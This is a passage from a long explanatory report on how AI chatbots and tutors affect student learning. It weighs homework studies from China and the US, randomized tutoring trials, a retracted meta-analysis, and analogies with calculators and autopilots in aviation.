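The education writer Benjamin Riley called this *the 50 percent problem* in an August 2026 essay, where he wrote that half of all students had fully outsourced their homework. The version published a month later, *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI*, corrects this to half of the students who had used AI for five months. Riley also asked Strömberg about users who worked unusually long hours. Only 20 students ever averaged 75 minutes an assignment after they started using AI, each for a single month, and none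 did so after more than five months of use.

Marks also fell more among heavier users. Students who reported using AI for up to an hour a week lost about 5% on monthly exams, and those who reported five hours or more lost 30%. This pattern is consistent with AI causing the loss, but students choose how much to use it, and those already losing interest in school may have used it more.

### Is the effect too large to believe?

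In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes, who manages the bank's Human Capital Project, calls the study careful and rigorous but describes a fall of 1.4 standard deviations as "extraordinarily large" for education research. A fall that large would take a student from the 50th percentile to about the 8th.

Part of this comes from the choice of unit. The 1.4 SD is the 20% loss divided by the spread of students' average marks across all their subjects, which is 14.7%. Averages vary less than marks in a single subject, because a student who is weak in mathematics may be strong in Chinese. In mathematics alone, the loss is 22% and the spread is 26%, which gives 0.84 SD. Most other studies measure effects in one subject, so 0.84 SD is the fairer comparison.

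A loss of 0.84 SD is still very large. It would move an average student to about the 20th percentile, and it is more than three times the fall in American mathematics scores after the pandemic, which Riley puts at about 0.25 SD. Strömberg and colleagues argue that their result is close to the 17% loss in the Turkish trial, but measured in SDs, the Chinese loss in mathematics is more than four times as large. Average marks on the Turkish exam were so low that a 17% loss was only 0.19 SD.

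The fall in study time also looks too small to explain the fall in marks. Students in this county study for 42 to 44 hours a week, including lessons, and AI saved them two to three hours of homework. That cut their study time by 5% to 6%, while their exam marks fell by 20%. Strömberg and colleagues reply that homework is unusually valuable because it is a form of retrieval practice. They also think that students who outsourced their weekend homework, the only kind with recorded times, probably outsourced weekday and classroom tasks too. This is plausible, but the records can't confirm it.

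### Objections to the method and the authors' replies

Students reported their own starting dates, sometimes years later. Teachers told them to look up when they had registered for each app, but nobody checked whether they did. Strömberg and colleagues point out that if students had started earlier than they said, their marks would have begun to fall before the reported date, which did not happen. If students gave too early a date, such as the day they opened an account they rarely used, the decline would look slower, but its eventual size would be the same.

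This reply is reasonable for most of the sample, but the earliest dates are odd. Some students said they had started in September or October 2022, before ChatGPT was released and almost a year before Doubao was. They must have used a weaker tool or given the wrong date, and neither seems likely to produce a large loss on exams.

Students also chose to start using AI, and something else may have changed in their lives at the same time. Demombynes gives the example of parents who leave to find work in another part of China. Their children's marks tend to fall, and those children might also turn to AI for help. Strömberg and colleagues answer that a loss this big almost never happens without AI. Among students not using it, only five had their average marks fall by more than 20% over six months. Demombynes accepts that such events could explain only a small part of the result, so the true effect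 may be somewhat smaller.

But if that reply is right that illness, bereavement and absent parents almost never lower a student's marks by 20%, then AI must lower the average user's marks more than the worst events in most teenagers' lives do. That is possible, since AI affects all subjects every week, but such a large effect is a reason to want the result repeated elsewhere.

Another concern is that only a fifth of students had never used AI by June 2025, and this comparison group might differ from the other students in ways that affect their marks. The two groups are similar in earlier marks, sex, family income and most other recorded traits. But the income records are hard to trust, because they show about half of families living on less than 500 yuan (around $70) a month in a county whose output is nearly $500 per person per month. It is more reassuring that the estimate stays at 20%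 when the researchers add to the comparison group students who had not yet started using AI but later would.

Teachers might also have changed their exams as more of their students used AI. The county sets some exams with the same questions for every school, and on these the loss was about 23%. The researchers also found no detectable change in non-users' marks as more of their classmates took up AI.

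In *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?* (Henkel, 2026), the Oxford researcher Owen Henkel discusses the study with Alyssa Van Camp. Their reservations are that students reported their own AI use, that the learning platform measured homework time only indirectly, and that the paper gives little information about the quality of the exams. The last reservation applies mainly to the monthly exams, since outside panels set the entrance exams. Riley asked three education researchers to review the method, and all three approved of it.

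None of these reviewers re-analysed the records. Strömberg and colleagues released the study in June 2026 as a discussion paper of the Centre for Economic Policy Research, a network of economists, and the paper's listing showed no revision by early August. The evidence that AI lowered marks in this county is strong, because the decline starts when students say they began using AI, grows with use and appears on several kinds of exam, but the size of the effect is less certain.

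### Is the loss shrinking?

Strömberg and colleagues also estimated the loss five months after students started using AI, and found that it fell from around 25% in early 2023 to around 16% by June 2025. The loss on monthly exams shrank in about the same way among students who said they started in October 2022, so the decline does not come only from a change in who was using AI. The researchers suggest that students or teachers were learning to adapt.

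But the 25% estimate depends on the students with the least believable starting dates. Anyone five months into using AI in February 2023 must have started in September 2022. The 16% estimate for June 2025 is a better guide to the typical user because it describes students who started in January 2025, when many more took up AI. The downward trend may partly reflect errors in the early data.

Riley doubts that a shrinking loss per user is reassuring, because the number of users is probably still growing. AI companies also now market agents to students, and these agents can complete a whole task with less student involvement than a chatbot needs.

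### Ten years of American mathematics homework

The Chinese study relies on students to say when they started using AI. Rismanchian and colleagues instead studied records from ALEKS, an online mathematics programme from the publisher McGraw Hill that more than four million students use each year. ALEKS adjusts its questions to what each student seems to know. McGraw Hill did not add AI tutoring or AI hints to it after ChatGPT came out, so any AI help had to come from outside.

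The study compares two kinds of problem. The acid problem from the start of this report is a typical word problem, which a student can paste into a chatbot and answer within seconds. A graph problem might require a student to read a plot and move its points on the screen, which is much harder to hand to a chatbot. If students became faster at mathematics, or a new cohort was weaker, performance on both kinds should change. If students were using chatbots, performance on word problems should change much more than performance on graph problems.

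One researcher sorted 100 problems by hand into word problems, graph problems and others. A language model matched 86% of those labels and then sorted the rest. The researchers calculated the average time students spent on each topic in every quarter from mid-2015 to mid-2025, covering 3.2 million attempts. Their statistical model allows some topics to take longer than others and removes any change that affected all topics in the same quarter. They then tested whether time spent on word problems diverged from time spent on graph problems after ChatGPT's release.

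Among college students, time on word problems fell by 2.8% per quarter relative to time on graph problems, which compounds to a 26.9% fall over eleven quarters. The fall was 31.3% among high school students and 9.0% among middle school students, with no detectable change in grade 5. The researchers think older students changed more because they work with less supervision and have easier access to AI.

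Before ChatGPT, college students had been getting slightly slower at word problems relative to graph problems, by about 0.7% per quarter. This trend would make the later fall look smaller than it was, and adjusting for it raises the estimated fall for college students to 35.8%.

### Why supervision is a useful test

Students could also have become faster at word problems for some reason unrelated to AI. To check, Rismanchian and colleagues examined 12.2 million response times from a test that more than 400 American colleges use to place new students in mathematics courses. Some students took the test in a supervised testing centre, and others took it at home with nobody watching.

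| Setting | What they measured | Change on word problems relative to graph problems, after eleven quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Practice, college | Time spent | −26.9% |
| Practice, high school | Time spent | −31.3% |
| Placement test, unsupervised | Time spent | −11.6% |
| Placement test, supervised | Time spent | No change |
| Placement test, unsupervised | Odds of a correct answer | +85% |
| Placement test, supervised | Odds of a correct answer | −25% |

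Students solved word problems faster only when they were unsupervised. The margin of error on the supervised result is about 3% either way, so the study could have detected even a modest change. If students had learned to solve word problems faster, they would also have been faster in the testing centre.

The supervised test also shows whether students learned less. Many students take the placement test, practise on ALEKS and then take the test again, and the analysis of answers uses this second test. ALEKS chooses most of the questions based on how well the student is doing, which would distort a comparison over time. But it picks one question in every session of 30 at random. Rismanchian and colleagues used only these random questions, which left 6,698 supervised answers to 66 questions, from mid-2020 to the end of 2025.

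On these, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. Odds are the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so a student who used to get 60% of word problems right had odds of 1.5. A 25% fall lowers the odds to 1.125, which means the student now gets about 53% right. On the unsupervised test the odds rose by 85%, which would take the same student from 60% to about 74%.

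The journalist Jill Barshay's column, which FutureEd published as *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI*, describes the supervised result as a fall from about 80% correct to about 60%. That would be a much bigger drop than the researchers estimated. They estimated that the odds of a correct answer fell by a quarter, which would lower a score of 80% (odds of 4 to 1) to 75% (odds of 3 to 1).

The estimate is also imprecise. The margin of error runs from a 2% fall in the odds to a 44% fall, so the student who was right 60% of the time could now be right between about 46% and just under 60% of the time. The p-value is 0.037. The researchers also randomly shuffled the labels "word problem" and "graph problem" among the questions 1,000 times. An effect at least as large as the one they found appeared in 5.6% of the shuffles, or in 2.7% when they swapped labels only between questions of similar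 difficulty. The loss of learning is therefore much less certain than the fall in study time, since none or almost none of the shuffles produced a fall that large.

Rismanchian and colleagues never observe anyone using AI. Their practice records and test results come from different groups of students, so they can't show that the students who rushed through word problems are the ones who later got them wrong. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, though evidence that students are bypassing the company's product is unlikely to help sell it.

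A decline in students' reading could also explain the supervised result, but it would not make students faster and more accurate when unsupervised. Word problems require more reading than graph problems, and many of these students were in high school during the pandemic. The answer records start only nine quarters before ChatGPT, which is a short period for spotting such a decline. AI explains all of these results better than anything else the researchers or their critics have suggested.

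The comparison will become less useful as AI improves. Newer models can read graphs and operate a web browser, so students can increasingly hand graph problems to AI too. If some already did so by 2025, the study's estimate of the drop in homework time is too low.

The American loss is much smaller than the Chinese one. By a standard conversion, a 25% fall in the odds is about 0.16 SD, close to the loss in the Turkish trial. The American figure is an average over all students, including those who never used AI, while the Chinese estimates describe only users. Even if half the college students accounted for the entire fall, their loss would be about 0.3 SD, well under half the Chinese loss of 0.84 SD in mathematics.

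## Why do some studies find that AI helps?

A chatbot can change how long students study and how much they learn per hour, and one can rise while the other falls. Contractor and Reyes gave both groups at Middlebury the same 35 minutes, so the 0.28 SD gain they found reflects learning per hour alone. The Chinese and American homework studies capture both effects, because students who finished early could use the saved time for something else.

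Students can learn more per hour with AI and still learn less overall if they study for less time, as a rough calculation shows. Without AI, the Middlebury session raised students' test scores by 1.02 SD above what they knew beforehand. Students with AI gained another 0.28 SD, so they learned about 27% more in the same time. In the Chinese county, homework time fell from 64 minutes to 45. If AI had made each remaining minute 27% more productive, students would have learned as much in those 45 minutes as in 57 minutes without AI, still about a tenth less than before. To break even, they would have needed to learn 42% more per minute.

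This calculation treats every minute as equally useful and applies a result from American undergraduates to Chinese teenagers, so its exact figures are not reliable. Exam marks also fell more than it predicts. Learning per minute probably fell too, since many students were having AI do the homework. Chinese users who took as long as non-users scored about the same, which fits that explanation.

Students don't always learn more with AI in the same amount of study time, however. The Nottingham students who practised Esperanto for a fixed 20 minutes learned about as much with ChatGPT as without it. How students use the chatbot in that time also matters, and Contractor and Reyes built a small economic model of this.

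### A model of tutoring and delegation

In the model, a student has to learn about a topic and write an essay on it. The student chooses how much effort to put into reading (r) and writing (w). Both produce knowledge, K = a·r + b·w, where a and b are the knowledge gained per unit of reading and writing effort. Writing also produces the essay, whose quality is Q = w + c·K, where c is how much each unit of knowledge improves the essay. The student cares about both knowledge and the essay's quality, and each extra unit of effort is more tiring than the last.

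AI can tutor a student, who then learns more from each hour of reading. It can also write the student's essay, which Contractor and Reyes call delegation. The quality of the essay, and so the reward for it, then depends on the AI and no longer on the student's own work. The student still has some reason to read and write, because knowledge is worth having for its own sake.

For example, suppose a, b and c all equal 1, and the student values a unit of knowledge and a unit of essay quality at 1 each. Given the model's cost of effort, the student's effort on each activity equals the value of one more unit of it. A unit of reading yields one unit of knowledge, which is worth 1 in itself and another 1 through the essay, so the student puts in 2 units. A unit of writing is worth the same 2, plus 1 for the text itself, so the student puts in 3. Now suppose tutoring raises the return to reading by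 half.

| | Reading effort | Writing effort | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Tutoring only | 3 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Delegation only | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Tutoring and delegation | 1.5 | 1 | 3.25 |

Tutoring makes each unit of reading teach more, so the student also reads more. Delegation reduces both kinds of effort. A student who uses AI for both tutoring and delegation ends up knowing less than one without AI, because the student has less reason to use the tutor, even though it is just as good. With different numbers, the gain from tutoring could outweigh the loss from delegation, so the model allows AI to raise or lower learning.

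The model also shows that delegating is tempting because the saved effort can make up for a worse essay. The student in this example would write an essay of quality 10.5 with a tutor's help, but would delegate once an AI could write one of about 7.4. If the student also valued the saved time, that threshold would be even lower. Better chatbots should therefore lead more students to delegate, while students who value learning more, out of interest or because a closed-book exam is coming, should delegate less.

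Contractor and Reyes built the model to explain results they already had, so its fit with those results is weak evidence for it. At Middlebury, students with AI spent 48% of their time writing, compared with 53% in the other group, and more of it reading and searching. They also enjoyed the task more. Both tutoring and delegation would shift effort away from writing, so the shift isn't evidence for one over the other. The model also predicts that students who use AI in different ways should learn different amounts, which Contractor and Reyes could check against the chat logs.

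### Results by type of use

A research assistant read the conversations of the students who used ChatGPT. Of these students, 61% were augmentation users, who asked for explanations or feedback, and 9% were automation users, who had ChatGPT write for them. Another 27% did both, and the rest chatted about other things. The table compares each group with all the students who had no access to AI, in standard deviations.

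| | Augmentation | Mixed | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of students | 46 | 20 | 7 |
| Share of essay text flagged as AI-written | 21% | 57% | 86% |
| Essay written with AI | +0.09 | +0.89 | +1.50 |
| Essay a week later, without AI | +0.23 | +0.25 | −0.14 |
| Test on the same day | +0.34 | +0.58 | +0.29 |
| Test a week later | +0.24 | +0.28 | −0.24 |

The automation users' essays were far better than anyone else's on the day, but a week later the advantage had gone. The model predicts this, but it is weak evidence about learning, because ChatGPT had written most of the first essays and the advantage was bound to shrink once the students had to write for themselves. Test scores are a better measure, and the automation users' scores also fell behind the control group's after a week. With seven students, though, the margin of error on that gap runs from about −1.0 SD to +0.5 SD.

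The students also chose how to use ChatGPT, and the groups differed before they started. Automation users got 43% of the questions right on the test before the session, while augmentation users got 27%. Five of the seven automation users were men, compared with about a quarter of the augmentation users. The grouping itself is uncertain, because when Contractor and Reyes had a language model sort the same conversations, it counted 18 automation users instead of seven. These comparisons are therefore suggestive at best. Researchers would have to assign the type of use at random to find out whether it matters.

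### Experiments that steered students

Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that randomly gave students either a plain AI tool or the same tool with something that pushed them towards learning. The push raised later unaided scores in four of them, by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. Kreijkes and colleagues (2026) found the smallest gain, 0.13 SD, when they required secondary students to take notes while using a chatbot to understand a text. Gallegos (2026) gave students written guidance and found a gain of 0.22 SD.

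The other two gains came from the Turkish trial and from Hou and colleagues' work with construction engineering. In Turkey, the students with GPT Tutor scored 0.18 SD above those with GPT Base, but no better than those with a textbook, so steering students only undid the harm done by GPT Base. The engineering trial is the clearest success. Its 95 undergraduates had never taken a construction course. One group revised with an AI assistant using a fixed sequence of prompts, another asked the same assistant whatever it liked, and a third had only lecture slides. On a test without AI, the group with fixed prompts scored 0.78 SD above the group that asked freely and well above the slides group. With about 30 students per group, the true gain could easily be half that size.

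The clearest failure is the Nottingham Esperanto trial, which was about six times as large. Students who got Franco and colleagues' written guide pasted fewer questions into the chatbot, but the guide did not raise their exam scores. Students who pasted heavily scored below those without AI, but they chose to paste, so they may have been weaker or less interested to begin with. The other failure came from Munich, where the programming tutor Iris did no better than ordinary ChatGPT.

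Gallegos's written guidance raised scores, while Iris had built-in limits and didn't, so we can't simply conclude that advice fails and built-in limits work. Contractor and Reyes read the six experiments as support for their model, and most of them do point that way. But four of the six succeeded, by very different amounts, and chance or differences between the courses could account for much of that pattern.

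In a statistics course in Tehran, instructions also changed students' questions more clearly than their results. Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Access*, gave two groups of students the same chatbot and taught one group rules for using it, such as asking for steps instead of answers. All of the trained group's practice chats put the reasoning ahead of the answer, though only 41% asked for step-by-step hints. In the other group, 22% put the reasoning first. The two groups did not reliably differ in what they could do alone, and guided use looked better only after the researchers regrouped students by how they had behaved. The researchers had assigned the 50 students to groups by hand, and only 37 remained in the final analysis.

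Restricting access can backfire too, as it did for the Berlin students who had to wait ten minutes to use their AI tutor. *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning* (190researchblog) reports that students with continuous access sent short, frequent questions as they got stuck. Those who had to wait sent many questions as soon as the tutor became available, which seemed to interrupt their reading.

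### Tutors in classrooms

Trials of AI tutors raise the same question on a larger scale, because most of these tools are set up to withhold answers. The trials' results range from clear gains to a clear loss.

| Trial | How students used the tutor | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard physics (Kestin and colleagues) | At their own pace | Active-learning class | Tutor ahead |
| Sierra Leone (Google) | In pairs, in lessons led by a teacher | Ordinary mathematics lessons | +0.26 SD |
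| Tennessee (Oreopoulos and Low) | By choice, during daily remedial sessions | Usual remedial sessions | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year |
| 19 universities (Li and colleagues) | In and out of class, as each instructor designed | Courses that had to wait a term | +0.26 to +0.32 SD |
| One US university (Liu and colleagues) | Tutor built into the course | Other sections of the course | −0.37 SD (final grades) |

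Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor with a class taught by active learning, in which students solve problems and discuss them instead of listening to a lecture. This is a demanding test, because active learning usually beats lecturing. The researchers designed the tutor around findings on how people learn, and the students who used it did better than those in class. Contractor and Reyes point out that students in this trial chose how long to work, so the result reflects both how long they studied and how much they learned per hour.

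The Sierra Leone trial kept students' lesson time the same. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes how teachers in 12 schools used Guided Learning, a mode of Gemini that asks questions instead of giving solutions, in half of their mathematics periods. The teacher introduced the topic, students worked with Gemini in pairs on a shared device, and the class then discussed what they had found. One student typed while the other took notes, and they swapped roles each lesson. Teachers prepared the opening prompts in advance, and the accounts were locked to Guided Learning. A monitor at each school kept the devices charged and reported cancelled lessons.

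This left students little chance to have the AI do their work for them. Google used another Gemini model to sort the chats, and it classified only 5% as mainly attempts to get an answer. About 69% of students in the Gemini classes completed the 12 hours the researchers had asked for, and the average was about 15 hours. Google's researchers had expected far less, because voluntary use of new educational tools often stays around 5%.

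The gain is uncertain, with a margin of error from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. Google compares it to 1.2 to 1.7 years of ordinary progress, but that figure is large mainly because a typical year in poorer countries adds only about 0.15 to 0.2 SD. Students who started out stronger also gained more. The estimates imply that a student who started one SD above the average gained about 0.45 SD, while one who started one SD below it gained about 0.06 SD. A tutor that mostly asks questions may suit students who already know enough to answer them, and Google suspects that weak reading and digital skills held the others back.

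Students in Tennessee had a similar tool and rarely used it. Oreopoulos and Low (*One Click Away*, 2026) randomly assigned low-performing students in 18 middle schools to practise mathematics on Khan Academy, a free website of lessons and exercises, during the remedial sessions they already attended. Its AI tutor, Khanmigo, coaches students without giving answers. Over a school year, students gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations, about what Khan Academy produces without an AI tutor. Nearly every student tried Khanmigo at least once, but "engagement was thin", according to the researchers, quoted in LA School Report. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that a keen student could use it as a good tutor, but "most students don't use it that way."

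The Tennessee sessions took place in scheduled school time, so supervision alone can't explain the difference from Sierra Leone. The lesson in Port Loko was the conversation with Gemini, so a student who ignored it had nothing else to do, whereas students in Tennessee had exercises they could finish without ever opening the chatbot. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports an even weaker result from two trials of an AI reading tutor for elementary school children. Nearly half of those left to use it independently never did, even though time was set aside for it, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. Adding a human tutor to encourage students raised use by only one to four minutes. Stanford SCALE's *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?*, a research summary, concludes from such trials that human oversight improves engagement but not achievement.

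With homework, by contrast, students given a tutor that withholds answers mostly ignore it, while students with an ordinary chatbot use it so much that many stop doing the work. Contractor and Reyes's model accounts for both. The tutor benefits students who value the knowledge, but it doesn't save them any effort on the assignment. An ordinary chatbot can help students learn or do the assignment for them, and students who mainly want to be finished let it do the assignment. Guardrails therefore work best when someone else decides that the student will use the tool, because a student with a phone can otherwise switch to a chatbot without them.

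Supervision may also produce gains without any AI. In *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal report large improvements from supporting and supervising the use of Khan Academy in boarding schools in Uttar Pradesh, India. The Sierra Leone gain might likewise come partly from the structured lessons and paired work built around Gemini, since the comparison classes had ordinary teaching. Google's researchers acknowledge this and describe what they tested as a combination of teaching, peer work and AI.

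In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues isolated the effect of AI by giving more than 6,000 middle school students in one Tennessee school district the same practice software. When students made mistakes, some got AI support and others got the software's ordinary help. Everyone took a test a week later. The strongest evidence of a gain was for students who had AI support and had to master each skill before moving on, but that gain was only marginally significant and mostly limited to material they had practised. Together with the Khanmigo result, this suggests that the AI itself often adds less than the lessons built around it.

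### Two university trials with opposite results

The two largest differences in the table are between university trials. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, recruited instructors of statistics, data analysis and similar subjects, and asked each to design AI tools for their own course. Some built tutors for exam practice, and others built simulated clients for students to interview. Li and colleagues randomly assigned courses to use the tools immediately or a term later. They used a difference-in-differences design to compare how exam results in the two groups had changed since earlier years.

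Scores on supervised exams rose by 0.32 SD when Li and colleagues analysed students individually and by 0.26 SD when they analysed whole classes. Both margins of error narrowly exclude zero. Students did not become more engaged or more satisfied with their courses. The researchers left out ten courses because students could have used AI in the exam, a rule they added after the trial began. The rule is sensible, since those exams could not measure unaided performance, but adding it late makes the result less secure.

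*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) compared sections of the same course, with and without an AI tutor, across the courses of 30 instructors at one American university. Final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower where students had the tutor. This is surprising, because course grades usually include some homework, which AI tends to improve. Course grades are also harder to interpret than supervised exam scores, because instructors may grade differently.

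Li and colleagues think the difference depends on who designed the tools. In their trial, instructors who knew their students designed the tools and kept adjusting them, while other trials gave everyone a product that researchers or administrators had chosen. That explanation is plausible, and most of the instructors made students attempt a problem before seeing an answer. But the instructors had volunteered, and people who volunteer to redesign a course may teach it with more energy that term. The trial also could not show which designs worked.

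The comparison group also matters, because students in the courses that had to wait could presumably still open ChatGPT at home, as most students do. Li and colleagues required every tool to go beyond what students were already doing, so they measured what a designed tool adds to ordinary chatbot use. Some of the gain could come from students asking the course tutor questions that they would otherwise have had ChatGPT answer outright. In that case the tools helped, but the trial doesn't show whether students learn more than they would with no AI at all.

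Supervision does not explain this result either, because students used many of the tools on their own time. Half of the instructors described uneven use, and one said that "some people used it a lot, while the rest used it once". The evidence fits a looser rule that tutors help when a teacher has made them part of the course and cares whether students use them.

### Who paid for the trials

Companies paid for some of the favourable evidence. Google ran the Sierra Leone trial with Fab AI, an education organisation. Google's charity, Google.org, and the Gates Foundation funded it. To limit bias, the researchers published their analysis plan in advance, and an outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini. In Britain, Medly, which sells an AI tutor for school exams, commissioned a trial of its own product. *Evaluating AI Tutoring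 at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports that students scored higher on written science answers after using the tutor for a short time, but the schools' own teachers entered the scores and many students dropped out. It concludes that the trial should be repeated before anyone claims that the tutor works.

University researchers ran the other trials in the table. Contractor and Reyes received funding from Middlebury College. Li and colleagues developed one of their platforms with a team at Google, though instructors could use others. Khan Academy had no part in designing or running the Tennessee trial, according to its founder, Sal Khan. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan emphasises a gain of 0.14 SD, the estimated effect of a full year of active use. Few students took part that fully, and the figure includes the effect of the ordinary exercises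 as well as the chatbot.

There are too few trials to separate the effect of funding from that of lesson design. Google's trial, for example, was the best supervised, but it was also run by the company that makes the product. Commercial funding can't explain all the gains, because independent trials, including those by Kestin and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, have found them too. But a company that pays for several trials can choose which products, schools and comparisons to test, even if it has a careful analysis plan.

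### Can reviews of the research settle it?

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, which should make it more reliable than any single trial. In the most influential one on this subject, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan combined 51 studies in 2025 and reported that ChatGPT improved learning performance by 0.867 SD, enough to lift an average student to about the 81st percentile. Education companies used the result to promote their products. According to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*, the paper had more than 500 citations and nearly half a million readers before Springer Nature retracted it in April 2026.

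The retraction followed a detailed critique by Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic of the Arctic University of Norway, which Plagiarism Today summarises in *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted*. Ingebrigtsen and Lukic found that Wang and Fan gave inconsistent counts of the studies they included and did not weight them properly. Wang and Fan's own chart of results implied an average of about 0.5 SD, a little over half of what they had claimed. They also mislabelled several studies, and included one that another journal had already retracted and others that were too small, or reported effects too large, to be credible. In many of the studies, the groups may have differed in more than their use of ChatGPT. Wang and Fan never answered the publisher's questions.

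The paper's larger problem was the studies it relied on, so correcting the arithmetic would not have been enough. In the National Education Policy Center's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, Ben Williamson of the University of Edinburgh describes further assessments. Alyssa Lawson and colleagues re-examined the studies behind two meta-analyses, including the retracted one, and found that most had not made a fair comparison. If the ChatGPT group also gets new lesson plans and more feedback, nobody can tell which of the three helped. Patrick O'Neill checked a sample of meta-analyses and concluded that none gave a valid basis for its claims.

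František Bartoš and colleagues analysed almost 70 meta-analyses of AI and learning, most of which had reported significant benefits. They found severe publication bias, which means that studies with disappointing results tend not to be published. This can greatly distort an average. For example, with 30 students in each group, a difference has to reach about 0.5 SD to be statistically significant. If journals print only significant results, published trials of this size will show gains of at least about 0.5 SD, even if the real effect is 0.1.

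Bartoš and colleagues also found that results varied so much between studies that an average means little. They think AI may well help students learn, but that the evidence so far can't support recommendations to schools. The individual trials are a better guide than the reviews, particularly trials that randomised students, tested them without AI and compared them with a group taught in the same way.

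Contractor and Reyes's pooled estimate of 0.19 SD avoids some of these faults, but it still combines very different tools and lessons. A school that plans to use a tutor in supervised lessons will learn more from the Sierra Leone and Tennessee trials than from that average. The GPT Base result and the homework records from China are the closest evidence for a school that lets students use ChatGPT unsupervised.

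## Does it matter if students cannot do the work without AI?

A student who does badly without AI may still do well in a job where AI is always available. Lower marks on the Gaokao matter a lot to a Chinese teenager who wants a university place, but few adults take closed-book exams. Employers mostly care about finished work, and many of the trials found that students produced better work when they had AI.

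### The calculator argument

People have often handed skills over to tools. Most adults can no longer work out a square root by hand or find their way across an unfamiliar city with a paper map, and hardly any of them mind. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, note that accounting software moved accountants from doing calculations to finding better tax strategies, which is arguably more skilled work.

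Teachers worried about calculators too. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies of calculators in school mathematics. In almost every grade, students who used them alongside ordinary lessons got better at pencil-and-paper work. The exception was grade 4, where heavy calculator use seemed to hold back average students' basic skills.

Tools also let people do work they could not do alone. Shen and Tamkin describe a study in which consultants without technical training used AI for data science. The consultants lost their new abilities when they lost the AI, and the researchers called the AI an "exoskeleton". But the consultants had no data science skills before, so they are better off as long as their firm keeps paying for the AI.

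Using AI well is also a skill, and some universities now teach it. Ohio State University announced in 2025 that every student from the class of 2029 onwards would graduate fluent in AI. It also wants them to be fluent in their own field, so it does not argue that unaided skill no longer matters.

The main weakness of the comparison with calculators is that a chatbot can do all of the acid problem, including setting up the equation, which makes it more like a navigation app. Most people accept that navigation apps leave them knowing their surroundings less well, because they rarely need that knowledge for anything else. Whether it matters if students lose algebra or essay writing therefore depends on what else they need those skills for.

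### When the tool is missing

The most common argument that it matters is that AI won't always be available. This argument is stronger for jobs where someone has to take over at once, a problem aviation regulators have thought about for years because of the autopilot. It is weak for most office work, because a worker can usually wait out a short outage.

In *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines that an analysis of flight data had found an increase in manual handling errors. It warned that constant use of automated systems could weaken a pilot's ability to recover an aircraft quickly, and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload was low. By early 2016, the FAA had not determined whether airlines were doing so.

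The FAA gave more specific advice in *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017). It advised airlines to train pilots in manual flying, test them on it, and encourage them to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand from time to time, when the captain judges that conditions allow it. It advised against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

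European advice is more cautious about pilots practising manual flying with passengers on board. In *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks airlines to assess carefully when pilots should practise and to monitor how precisely they fly. The advice is not mandatory, and the agency decided that the problem did not justify a safety directive. Some European airlines require full automation except at take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible.

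Both regulators credit the autopilot with making flying safer, but they want pilots to keep practising without it, and the FAA also wants them to pass tests without it. *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), by RASG-PA, a regional safety group for the Americas, cites an airline industry survey in which many pilots said they had noticed their manual skills getting worse. The survey relies on pilots' own reports, and the regulators' advice is based more on flight data and expert judgement than on experiments.

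Schools could copy this approach by letting students use AI for some work and testing them regularly without it. But pilots learn to fly by hand before they rely on the autopilot, while a student who has had AI do their algebra since age 13 has no earlier skill to maintain.

### Checking what AI produces

Someone who relies on AI still has to notice when it is wrong. In the Turkish trial, students copied GPT Base's faulty solutions and lost marks. Shen and Tamkin studied a similar problem among programmers. Tamkin works for Anthropic, and Shen did the research as part of the company's fellowship programme.

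The 52 programmers in the study had never used Trio, a set of tools for writing Python programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks and could search the web. Half also had an assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution on request. Afterwards, everyone took a 27-point quiz without AI.

The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower (0.74 SD, p = 0.010). Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% reduction, though 4.15 points is about 15% of the available marks. The group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent several minutes writing questions to the assistant.

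The gap was largest on the debugging questions, which ask people to find and explain errors in code. A typical programmer without AI ran into three errors while working and had to fix them, while a typical programmer with AI ran into one. Fixing errors is the practice people need to check AI's code later. But Shen and Tamkin did not plan to compare question types, so that result is weaker evidence than the overall score.

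Scores also varied with how people used the assistant. Four who had it write everything finished in about 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Seven who only asked it about concepts took about 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it, and scored 86%. The groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, but the pattern resembles the one at Middlebury, where students who asked for explanations kept more of their gains.

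In an early pilot for the study, about 35% of the programmers told to work without AI used it anyway, and around a quarter still did after stricter warnings. Because participants earned a flat fee for finishing, many probably used AI just to finish sooner. Shen and Tamkin switched to a different recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings.

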